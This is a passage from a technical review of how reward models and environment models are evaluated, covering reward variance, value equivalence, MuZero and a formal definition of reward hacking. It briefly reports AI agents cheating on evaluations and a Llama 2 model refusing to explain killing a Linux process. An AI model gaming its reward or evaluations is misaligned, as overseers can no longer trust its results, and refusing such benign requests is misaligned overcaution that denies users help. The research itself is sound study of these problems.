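A reward model's errors may also depend on something the policy can control, such as response length. Suppose a reward model adds one point to any response that contains a needless apology, and the starting policy writes one such response in 1,000. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so the bonus lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-16 sampling has only a 1.6% chance of drawing one. But if responses with and without an apology otherwise score the same, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the odds of an apology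 by exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000, so 96% of responses would contain an apology.

A real training run may stop long before it reaches that policy. Still, a policy that can learn to produce an error is more exposed to it than a procedure that only chooses among samples. This may be one reason accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results.

### The same ranking at a hundredth of the scale

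A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still produce a poor policy. Suppose a starting policy gives three responses with equal probability, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the best policy gives each response with probability proportional to exp(r/β). The table compares training on the true reward with training on the same reward divided by 100.

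| Reward used in training | Probability of the response worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 2 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| True reward | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 2.00 |
| True reward divided by 100 | 30.1% | 33.2% | 36.7% | 1.07 |

Both rewards have perfect accuracy, and the EPIC and STARC distances between them are zero because these distances ignore scale. Ignoring scale is reasonable when the optimizer only maximizes return, since the same policy is best at any scale. Here, however, the objective also includes a penalty, so dividing the reward by 100 has the same effect as making the penalty 100 times stronger. Best-of-n sampling would be unaffected by the change in scale.

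If the scale is wrong by the same factor everywhere, a developer can correct it by normalizing the scores or lowering β. This doesn't work if the scale varies between prompts. Suppose the reward model divides the true reward by 100 on only half of the prompts. The average true reward is then about 1.53, and a β low enough to fix the affected prompts would almost remove the penalty on the rest. Accuracy is still 100%, but the problem shows up in a Pearson distance that uses one scale for all prompts, which is now 0.38.

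### Scores that hardly vary

The example describes the policy that training would eventually reach. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how long training takes to improve a policy, and finds that this can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

The reason is easiest to see in a simple policy that has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. Raising a response's logit makes the response more probable relative to the others. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient training changes each logit at a rate proportional to

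probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

If the policy's common responses all have nearly the same score, the second factor is close to zero and the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores with the reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. In the three-response example, the reward variance is 0.67 for the true reward and 0.000067 for the shrunken one.

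They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

This result applies to all language models and to any reward, including the true one. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. To rule out the possibility that updates start small but quickly grow, the proof shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the training objective are also small.

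A reward model can rank every response correctly and still have arbitrarily low variance, because the gaps between its scores can be tiny. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training take arbitrarily long to reach a given improvement. They also construct an almost completely inaccurate one that makes training fast. It scores one good response far above all the others and ranks the rest in the wrong order. With a hundred responses, its accuracy is at most 2%, like that of the earlier proxy that ranked the best response first and reversed the others.

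At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so an accurate reward model is not necessarily slow. The result is specific to policy gradient training. For best-of-n sampling, no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one.

The best reward model depends on the starting policy because the reward variance depends on what the policy writes. Suppose responses A and B are both excellent, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to B. A policy that often writes A but almost never writes B will learn quickly from the first reward model and very slowly from the second. The second reward model is better for a policy that often writes B but almost never writes A. This may partly explain why reward models from a different model family than the policy produced poor policies in *RewardBench 2*.

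The theorems assume exact gradients and very small training steps, and the results that compare reward models also assume a separate logit for each response. Actual training estimates gradients from samples and uses a neural network, so experiments are needed to show whether reward variance matters in practice.

### Experiments with reward variance

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with seven rewards. One was ArmoRM, a public reward model that served as the gold model. They fitted five proxies to its labels, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy itself instead of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They made a sixth proxy by dividing the gold model's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt.

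They normalized each reward by the spread of its scores over all prompts and responses. Reward variance here is therefore roughly the share of the total variation that lies between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, and the policy cannot use it to choose a better response.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
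|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Training with the shrunken gold scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, a proxy even worked better than the gold model, whose scores varied less between responses.

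That advantage was temporary, because with longer training the true reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may start to fall. Accurate rewards also typically reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. These results therefore matter most to a developer with a limited training budget.

The shrunken reward is also artificial, since half of its prompts give the policy almost nothing to learn from. If the gold scores vary equally on all prompts, the Pearson distance between this reward and the gold model is about 0.38, so measuring that distance would have revealed the problem.

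To see what predicts the gain in true reward, Razin and colleagues calculated correlations across the six proxies after one epoch. They repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Pythia-1B, in four versions. Each accuracy figure is the average of accuracy on the policy's responses and accuracy on UltraFeedback responses.

| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy | Average of variance and accuracy |
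|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, starting policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The correlation of 0.83 between reward variance and true gain is by far the highest of the five, but with only six proxies, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The low correlations for accuracy are partly due to the design, since one of the six proxies had perfect accuracy and deliberately low variance. The most consistent result is that variance and accuracy together predicted the gain better than either did alone, though only barely in the third experiment, where the five trained proxies had similar variances. This makes sense because variance affects how fast the proxy reward rises,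 and accuracy affects how much of that rise is also a rise in true reward.

Of the five trained proxies, the one trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback responses but the least accurate on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this pattern of accuracy were poor for training policies and tended to cause overoptimization. But Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on the policy's own responses. Their reward models differed only in label noise, so accuracy on one source of responses may have predicted accuracy on another.

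In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Which reward model produced the largest true gain depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score but the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gain in the reward being optimized, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest true gain, so high variance alone is not enough either.

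Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but may not speed up learning. When the variance is low, random noise can dominate the gradient estimates, and multiplying the scores amplifies this noise too. In preliminary tests, such rescaling did not change the overall pattern. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to put larger gaps between the scores of good and bad responses, but leave open how best to do this.

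### Which errors slow training, and which speed it up

The logit formula also explains why two reward models that make the same number of errors can have different effects. In April 2026, Shang and colleagues used it to classify errors by how they change the growth of the true reward.

| Error | Effect on training | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to give it | The policy gives it often enough to learn from it |
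| A bad response scores above the policy's average but below the best one | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it | The policy gives it more often than the best response |
| A response wrongly scores below the policy's average | Usually none | It is not the best response, and similar responses do not score highly |
| A response that the policy almost never gives has a wrong score | Very little | It is rare enough for the length of training |
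| A mediocre response scores too low | Helpful: the policy avoids getting stuck on it | The policy gives it more often than the best response |

To see how an error can help, suppose the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. The policy gives the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, so its average reward is −0.62. By the formula, the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, while the mediocre response's logit rises at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. Once the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time, the average reward approaches 0.8 and all the updates become small.

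If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.98, and only the best response scores above it, so only its logit rises. Shang and colleagues simulated policies with these rewards. With correct scores, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and stalled, but with the error it moved directly to the best one. The less likely the best response was at the start, the larger this difference became.

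They also proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long. If the starting policy gives the best response with probability p, training with correct scores takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13), and training with the error takes at most on the order of 1/p. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows slowly as p falls, and is only about 3, ignoring constant factors, when p is one in a million.

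The proof treats responses as unrelated, but a language model uses the same parameters to produce all of them. Shang and colleagues showed that if the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning the mediocre response does not necessarily delay learning the best one. If the two are opposed in the model's internal representation, the delay is longer, and the policy may never reach the best response. A developer would therefore need to know a lot about the policy to predict which errors help, and deliberately adding errors would be risky.

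Shang and colleagues used partial credit in a more practical test. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions in the same response, one of which might be to start with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. If a response is correct only when it follows both instructions, both rewards score every correct response above every incorrect one, so both have perfect accuracy on pairs of correct and incorrect responses.

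The two rewards could still produce very different results. When one instruction was much easier for the starting policy, partial credit sometimes led the policy to learn only that instruction, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some exceptions, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. This can happen when the policy almost never follows both instructions at the start, because it has almost no successes to learn from.

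Shang and colleagues also used the classification to derive the modified accuracy described earlier, which doesn't count a misranking as an error when every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually led to lower selection regret than ordinary accuracy. The pattern was similar when a GPT model, rather than a gold model, judged the trained policies. The modified accuracy takes little extra compute compared with training, since it only requires sampling and scoring some of the policy's responses.

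But the measure was still a weak predictor, and it can be too lenient. If the rejected responses in a test come from much weaker models, a reward model may score all of them below the policy's average. The reward model would then pass every item, even if it scored the preferred responses lower than the rejected ones. The measure also ignores how far apart the scores are, so it cannot detect the slow training that Razin and colleagues describe. Shang and colleagues suggest that any measure based only on rankings may be unreliable, because rankings may contain too little information about the true reward.

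### Updating the reward model during training

In all these comparisons, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (January 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates part of the reward model after each round of policy training.

R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the activations the policy produces while processing a response. A small added component combines these with the reward model's own representation of the response. After each round, R2M updates only this component and the final layer that outputs the score, which takes far less compute than retraining the whole reward model.

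The updates use no new human labels. For each prompt, R2M treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It also adds a term that pushes the scores of responses to the same prompt further apart, because the researchers noticed that these scores often became nearly identical late in training. This addresses the problem of low reward variance.

With Llama-3-8B as the policy and RLOO as the training method, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 28.4% to 34.5%. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate was only 25.4%, which suggests that the hidden states contain useful information. Without the term that spreads out the scores, the win rate was 32.3%. On a summarization task with a different policy, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%.

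Choosing the reward model with the higher accuracy before training would have led to a worse policy. On UltraFeedback test pairs, the original reward model was 72.3% accurate. R2M started at 69.2% because its new component was still untrained, but it reached 78.6% by the end and produced the better policy. When a reward model changes during training, testing it only at the start doesn't measure the reward used for most of training.

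The main risk is that R2M learns from its own judgments. If it overrates apologies, the highest-scoring response to a prompt will often contain one, and the update will reinforce the mistake. The rise in accuracy suggests such errors did not dominate in these experiments. However, the test pairs were fixed in advance, so they may not include the kinds of responses a policy learns to write when it exploits the reward model.

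## What has decision-aware model learning found about scoring a model by its use?

Like reward models, the environment models in model-based reinforcement learning are fit for one purpose and used for another. An environment model predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and the agent plans with these predictions. Developers usually fit the model to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible, much as they fit a reward model to make annotators' choices probable. But a plan may depend on only a few of the predictions, so a model that predicts better overall can still lead to worse plans. Research on decision-aware model learning looks for ways to fit and score an environment model by the decisions it supports.

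### Better predictions, worse control

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 environment models for cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 for HalfCheetah. They planned with each model and compared the resulting reward with the model's log-likelihood, a measure of how probable a set of test transitions was under the model. Models with a higher likelihood tended to lead to more reward when the test transitions came from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when the transitions covered the whole range of states.

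Likelihood was also a poor guide to when to stop training. On cartpole, the reward peaked and then declined while the error on held-out transitions was still slowly falling, so picking the model with the lowest held-out error would have missed the one that earned the most reward.

The most direct evidence that likelihood can miss a serious fault in a model comes from an attack by Lambert and colleagues. They took a cartpole model that led to a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Because they searched for this fault deliberately, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such faults.

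They also tried giving more weight to transitions near the best path. This improved control when training data were scarce, but models trained only on data very close to the path did worse because their predictions were unreliable once the agent strayed from it. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance, so it is impractical for new tasks. The mismatch extends beyond these two tasks. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the later research and concluded that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the agent's actions.

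### Measuring the error in expected value

Three years before the problem had a name, Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that fitting the full distribution of next states is "an overkill". An agent that plans by comparing the values of states, meaning the expected returns from them, needs only the expected value of the next state. Their method, value-aware model learning, therefore penalizes the error in that quantity:

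value error = | sum over next states of (true probability − predicted probability) × value |

Suppose an action leads to one of three states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table compares two environment models when only the third state is valuable and when only the first is.

| Model | Predicted probabilities | KL divergence | Value error, values (0, 0, 10) | Value error, values (10, 0, 0) |
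|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |

B is far better by KL divergence, which likelihood training minimizes. But when only the third state is valuable, A gives the correct expected value of 2, while B gives 2.5. A is badly wrong about the first two states, but this doesn't affect the expected value because they are worth the same.

The error can change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent can also take a safe action that always leads to a state worth 2.2. An agent using A correctly chooses the safe action, while an agent using B chooses the risky one and gets 0.2 less on average. If only the first state is valuable, the risky action is worth 5, but its predicted value under A is 1. An agent using A would then choose the safe action and get 2.8 less than an agent using B, which would correctly choose the risky one.

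A good enough predictor is safe for any task, because the KL divergence limits the value error:

value error ≤ largest value × √(2 × KL divergence)

The limit is 10.5 for A and 1.4 for B, so it is loose here. It can be much looser, because if all states have the same value, the value error is zero no matter how wrong the predictions are.

The main difficulty is that the agent doesn't know the values in advance, so Farahmand and colleagues minimize the largest error over a set of possible value functions. If the set contains every function with values between 0 and 10, the largest error is 4 for A and 0.5 for B, so B scores better, as it does under likelihood. The method improves on likelihood only if the developer can narrow the set.

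The worst case is also hard to compute. *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) avoids computing it by using the agent's own value estimates. In value iteration, a standard planning method, the agent starts with a rough estimate of every state's value and repeatedly improves it. Each round requires only the expected value of the next state under the current estimate, so Farahmand fits a new environment model each round to predict that quantity accurately.

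### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked which environment models are interchangeable for planning. Their definition uses the Bellman update, the basic step of many planning methods, which re-estimates the value of a state under a given policy:

new value = expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state

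Two environment models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update in every state for every combination of policy and value function from those sets. The models can still differ in predictions that don't affect these updates.

The more policies and functions the sets contain, the fewer models qualify. In the three-state example, a model has two free numbers, because its probabilities must sum to 1. Each new value function can fix one of them:

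| Value functions the model must get right | Acceptable probabilities |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| (0, 0, 10) | p, 0.8 − p and 0.2, for any p from 0 to 0.8 |
| (0, 0, 10) and (10, 0, 0) | Only 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |

Adding a function such as (10, 0, 10) changes nothing, because it is the sum of the two already there. Policies narrow the choice in a similar way. If no policy in the set ever takes some action, the model can predict anything about its effects.

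Grimm and colleagues proved a limit on how much freedom remains. With S states, A actions, m policies and k value functions, none of them redundant, the set of acceptable transition probabilities has at most

S × (S × A − m × k)

dimensions. A problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 free probabilities. Four policies and 10 value functions reduce the limit to 36,000, and each further function lowers it by 400. With 100 functions it reaches zero, and only the true probabilities remain.

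This freedom helps when an environment model is too small to represent everything. Likelihood training spreads a model's limited capacity over all transitions and may miss a model that is perfect for the task. For example, if an agent could represent only A and B, likelihood training would select B even when A is value equivalent to the environment. Grimm and colleagues compared the two methods using models of limited size on a four-room grid, a simple catching game and cartpole. Training for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when the limits were tight.

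### Proper value equivalence

Value equivalence over all possible functions requires a model to copy the environment perfectly, even in details that never affect a return. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement by considering only the actual values of policies. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the environment, from every state.

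If the first two states in the example have the same value under every policy, Model A is acceptable even when the set includes all policies. The function (10, 0, 0) no longer rules it out, because no policy has those values. Similarly, a model can predict anything about the background of an image if the background never affects the return. In the four-room grid, one proper value equivalent model allowed diagonal moves that the real grid does not, yet every policy had the correct value.

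Grimm and colleagues proved that if a model is proper value equivalent for all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, then an optimal policy in the model is also optimal in the environment. The guarantee fails if the set omits even one policy, because that policy may be the only optimal one. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies, too many to check one by one.

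The idea is close to the equivalence behind the STARC distances, which treat two rewards as the same if they rank all policies in the same order. Both ignore differences that don't affect the choice of policy.

### What MuZero's model gets right

The best-known example of value equivalence in practice is MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi and set records on Atari video games. MuZero converts the current position or screen into a hidden state. Its environment model then predicts the rewards, values and likely moves that would follow a sequence of actions, and MuZero searches through these predictions to choose a move. The training objective does not require the model to predict the next screen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this approach as deliberate "misspecification", in which the model predicts values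 correctly even when it mispredicts what the agent will observe.

The 2020 paper describes MuZero and four earlier planners as forms of value equivalence. MuZero was the only one of the five trained on both many policies and many functions, and the researchers suggest that this may explain its stronger performance. In 2021, Grimm and colleagues proved, under a smoothness assumption, that a low MuZero loss guarantees a small error in proper value equivalence, but only for MuZero's current policy. Optimal planning needs a much larger set of policies. When they added a loss for stored past policies, a version of MuZero improved by a small but significant amount across 57 Atari games.

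In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on cartpole, a lunar landing task and the Atari game Breakout, then used each agent's model to predict the returns of different policies. The predictions were less accurate for policies that were further from the one that had collected the data. This limits planning, which is meant to find a policy better than the current one.

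MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favors moves to which its current policy already assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for these moves. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect. Both methods give up some possible improvement to avoid exploiting errors in a learned function.

### Wrong values and new tasks

A value-aware score is unreliable when the value estimates it uses are inaccurate. Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent's value estimates are inaccurate early in training and may therefore guide its environment model poorly. They add an ordinary prediction loss, the kind of training that value-aware methods were meant to replace, to keep the early stages stable.

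Such problems may help explain why early value-aware methods brought little gain with neural networks despite the theory. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) investigates this shortfall and proposes a compromise that keeps the ordinary prediction error but weights each part by how strongly the current value estimate depends on that part.

A model fitted to one task may also fail on another. In the three-state example, model A was perfect until the valuable state changed, and then its error was 4. Likelihood training has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on the values. The thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch is often tolerable when an agent has a single fixed task but critical when the environment changes.

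MuZero has difficulty even with a local change in reward. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) considers a case where the reward changes in one zone and the agent gathers new experience only there. MuZero updates its values from stored runs, so its targets for states outside the zone stay the same, although the best action in those states may have changed. A better environment model alone would not fix this failure, because it comes from how MuZero learns values.

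### Equal averages, different risks

Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, found that proper value equivalence is not enough for goals that also depend on how much the return varies, because it guarantees only the correct average. An investor, for instance, may accept a lower average return to avoid a large loss.

Their example has one state and two actions. Action a gives a reward of 0, while action b gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. A model in which both actions always give 0 is proper value equivalent, since every policy has an average return of 0. But with γ = 0.5, an agent that always chooses b gets a return between −2 and 2, with all values equally likely. The worst tenth of these returns average −1.8. A cautious agent should therefore choose a, but it can't learn this from the model, where the two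 actions are identical.

Kastner and colleagues proved that proper value equivalence guarantees optimal planning only for goals that depend solely on the average return. Policy regret has the same limitation because J is an average. A reward model with low regret could still lead to a policy that occasionally does something terrible, unless the true reward penalizes such an outcome enough to lower the average noticeably.

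A model that reproduces the full distribution of returns for every policy would suffice for planning under any attitude to risk, but learning one is infeasible in practice. The researchers therefore match only chosen statistics of the returns. For example, if a model gets the mean and variance right, an agent can use it to plan optimally when the goal is to maximize the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

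The researchers tested a version of this method on a simulated option-trading task, where the goal was to maximize the average of the worst outcomes. They varied the share of outcomes that counted as the worst. When the share was below about 80%, the new method did significantly better than the same algorithm without an environment model. The version with a proper value equivalent model did poorly when the share was small. The new method's lead over likelihood training grew as they added irrelevant features to the task.

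### A loss that prefers false certainty

Training for value equivalence can produce the wrong model even when the values are accurate. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) studied losses that compare the value of a predicted next state with the value of the actual next state. They proved that these losses are biased when the environment model is stochastic, meaning that it draws its predicted next state at random.

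The reason is that a single draw differs from the average. If we compare one predicted state with one real state, the expected squared difference is

(value error)² + variance of values in the model + variance of values in the environment

The model can lower the middle term by becoming less random. In the three-state example with values (0, 0, 10), the true probabilities have a value error of 0 and a variance of 16, for a total loss of 0 + 16 + 16 = 32. A model that never predicts the valuable third state has a value error of 2 and a variance of 0, for a total of 2² + 0 + 16 = 20. The loss is therefore lower for the wrong model, and more data would not correct this.

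Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several predictions from the model, estimating their variance and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, the true probabilities then have a loss of 16 and the wrong model has a loss of 20.

MuZero also uses this loss to learn its values, which creates a further problem. Even with a perfect stochastic model, the predicted state often differs from the real one, and the loss pulls their values together. In the example, it would move the values of all three states toward their average of 2. The variance correction doesn't recover the separate values, so the researchers recommend learning them with a standard temporal-difference loss, which updates each state's value from the reward and the value of the next state.

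These problems don't arise with the deterministic models that MuZero normally uses, because such a model always makes the same prediction. Voelcker and colleagues also proved that, under continuity assumptions, a deterministic model can be good enough in a random environment. It can predict a hidden state worth exactly 2, the correct expected value, without predicting any of the three states.

They tested the losses on 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, using stochastic models too simple to represent the environments fully. The corrected loss gave the most accurate values except in nearly deterministic environments, where the correction made no difference. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even there, because the models started out highly random.

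Results on harder tasks were mixed. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on three tasks with a simulated humanoid, but it made less difference on four tasks with a simulated dog. Stochastic models worked better than deterministic ones for the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic. For the humanoid, a deterministic model did best, but there was no real progress without an additional loss for predicting the next hidden state. Value-aware losses can therefore recover the right values in random environments, but they need the right correction and, on difficult tasks, an ordinary prediction loss as well.

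### Choosing simulated people to train robots

In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mismatch in models of human behavior. Developers often train robots with simulated people because practice with real ones is slow and can be dangerous. They usually judge a simulation by how closely it resembles recorded human behavior. The researchers asked whether the simulation with the closest resemblance also trains the best robot.

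They compared models on two tasks. In the first, a car had to drive fast and safely among other vehicles on a highway. Of the eight models of the other drivers, three followed traffic rules fitted to recordings from German motorways, three were neural networks trained on the same recordings, and two accelerated at random. In the second task, a robot hand had to reach a person's hand to receive an object, and there were six models of the giver.

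For each behavior model, they trained policies with three random seeds. They refitted every type of behavior model in that task to separate recordings, tested each policy with all of them, and used the average reward as the result. They then calculated each metric's selection regret, scaled so that 0 means the metric picked the best model for training and 1 means it picked the worst.

Most of the metrics compare summaries of recorded and simulated movements. The researchers produced these summaries with either a neural network or principal components, a simpler statistical method, and tried several settings for each. The table gives the range of regrets across these settings.

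| Metric | Highway driving | Object handover |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, neural network | 0.00–0.85 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance, principal components | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Coverage, neural network | 0.00–0.61 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Coverage, principal components | 0.00–0.20 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence of accelerations | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence, average over features | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Selecting by the Fréchet distance, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are, gave the worst handover model under every setting. Coverage measures how much of the recorded behavior has a close match in the simulation. Selecting by coverage with principal components gave a good model for driving but the worst one for the handover, and selecting by the average KL divergence did the same. A developer who had checked either of these two metrics only on driving would have had good reason to trust it,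 and would then have chosen the worst handover model.

Density, which measures how closely simulated behavior clusters around recorded examples, did better. Its regret was at most 0.07 in the handover task and usually 0.01 in driving with principal components, but it was 0.44 or more in most driving tests with the neural network. The handover result could be luck, because at least three of the six givers had a regret of 0.07 or less, so a random choice would have done as well at least half the time. Jiang and colleagues use the average regret of all their metrics as the baseline for a random choice, but that average depends on which metrics they included, so a metric that beats it is not necessarily better than chance.

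Another comparison shows that training a policy with the type of driver it will be tested with isn't always best. The researchers tested policies with the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule-based driver model that almost never crashed. The policy trained with it earned 26.9, but policies trained with five of the other seven types earned more. Three of those five types were the neural networks, which crashed in 45% to 63% of their simulations.

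The researchers suggest that difficult partners may have prepared the policies for a wider range of situations. But difficulty alone is not enough, since the drivers that accelerated at random crashed even more often and produced poor policies. The pattern was also less clear in the handover task, where both sides have to cooperate.

One limitation is that the average reward gives every type of test partner equal weight, including drivers that behave unlike any real person. This favors policies that cope with strange behavior, an ability that a metric of human likeness is unlikely to predict. The study did not test the policies with real people, and a more humanlike simulation might have a greater advantage there.

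## What do these ideas imply for testing alignment?

A test of alignment checks whether an AI system does what its designers want. Research on environment models suggests how to report the result of such a test. An environment model is value equivalent only for a chosen set of policies and value functions. Similarly, a reward model is only good enough for a particular use, and an evaluation should name:

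- the policies that training could produce
- the environments in which those policies will act, including the prompts they will receive
- the optimizer, and how hard it optimizes

Changing any of these can reverse the result. In the hundred-response example, the proxy that ranks the worst response highest does no harm if the policy can never give that response. The agent that learned the order A, C, B had no regret until A became unreachable. In *RewardBench 2*, the best reward model for best-of-16 sampling led to one of the weaker PPO policies.

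Reporting that a reward model is 90% accurate leaves out which language model produced the responses, which prompts were used, and how many responses the reward model chose among. It would be more useful to report that using it to choose among 16 responses from a given language model to a given set of coding prompts lost 5% of the possible gain.

### Objective mismatch in language-model training

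Lambert and Calandra (2023) applied the idea of objective mismatch to RLHF in *The Alignment Ceiling*. Both had worked on the 2020 study that named the problem for environment models. They point out that developers build the reward model, train the policy and evaluate the result as separate steps, and assume that success in one means success in the next. But the final model can behave badly even when the reward model does well on held-out pairs and the policy's reward rises throughout training. One of their examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because it confused stopping a program with killing a living thing.

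Researchers studying environment models can usually measure the mismatch because the environment supplies a true reward. RLHF has no such reward, so Lambert and Calandra called for better tests of reward models, including their consistency, calibration and resistance to adversarial attacks. At the time, reward models' accuracy on held-out data usually peaked at 60% to 75%, and they wanted to know how much of the remaining error was unavoidable. They argued that DPO reduces the mismatch between reward model and policy but does not solve the problems of choosing preference data and evaluating the result.

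Researchers have since built many of these tests and checked whether the scores predict the outcome of training. Accuracy has been a fairly good guide for best-of-n sampling but a poor one for choosing among good reward models for PPO. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, calibration error was of little use for either.

Lambert and Calandra also thought the link between policy training and evaluation contributed least to the mismatch. That is less clear now that AI agents sometimes cheat on the evaluations themselves.

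### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

J(π₂) > J(π₁) under the proxy, but J(π₂) < J(π₁) under the true reward

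A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy that raises the proxy return lowers the true return. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may give the same return to policies whose true returns differ. A constant proxy is unhackable only because it gives every policy the same return.

Their main theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random. Over this set, a proxy that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. (The theorem assumes that the true reward isn't constant either.)

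This is a much stronger condition than ranking all responses correctly. Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

The proxy has perfect accuracy. A policy that always gives B earns 1 under both rewards. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time earns 1.2 under the proxy but only 0.8 under the true reward. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. The proxy would rule out every such reversal only if it scored B exactly halfway between A and C, as the true reward does.

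This follows from the geometry behind the STARC distances, which came a year later. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions in the space of policies, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The theorem shows that such a change exists, and the STARC distances bound how much it can lower the true return.

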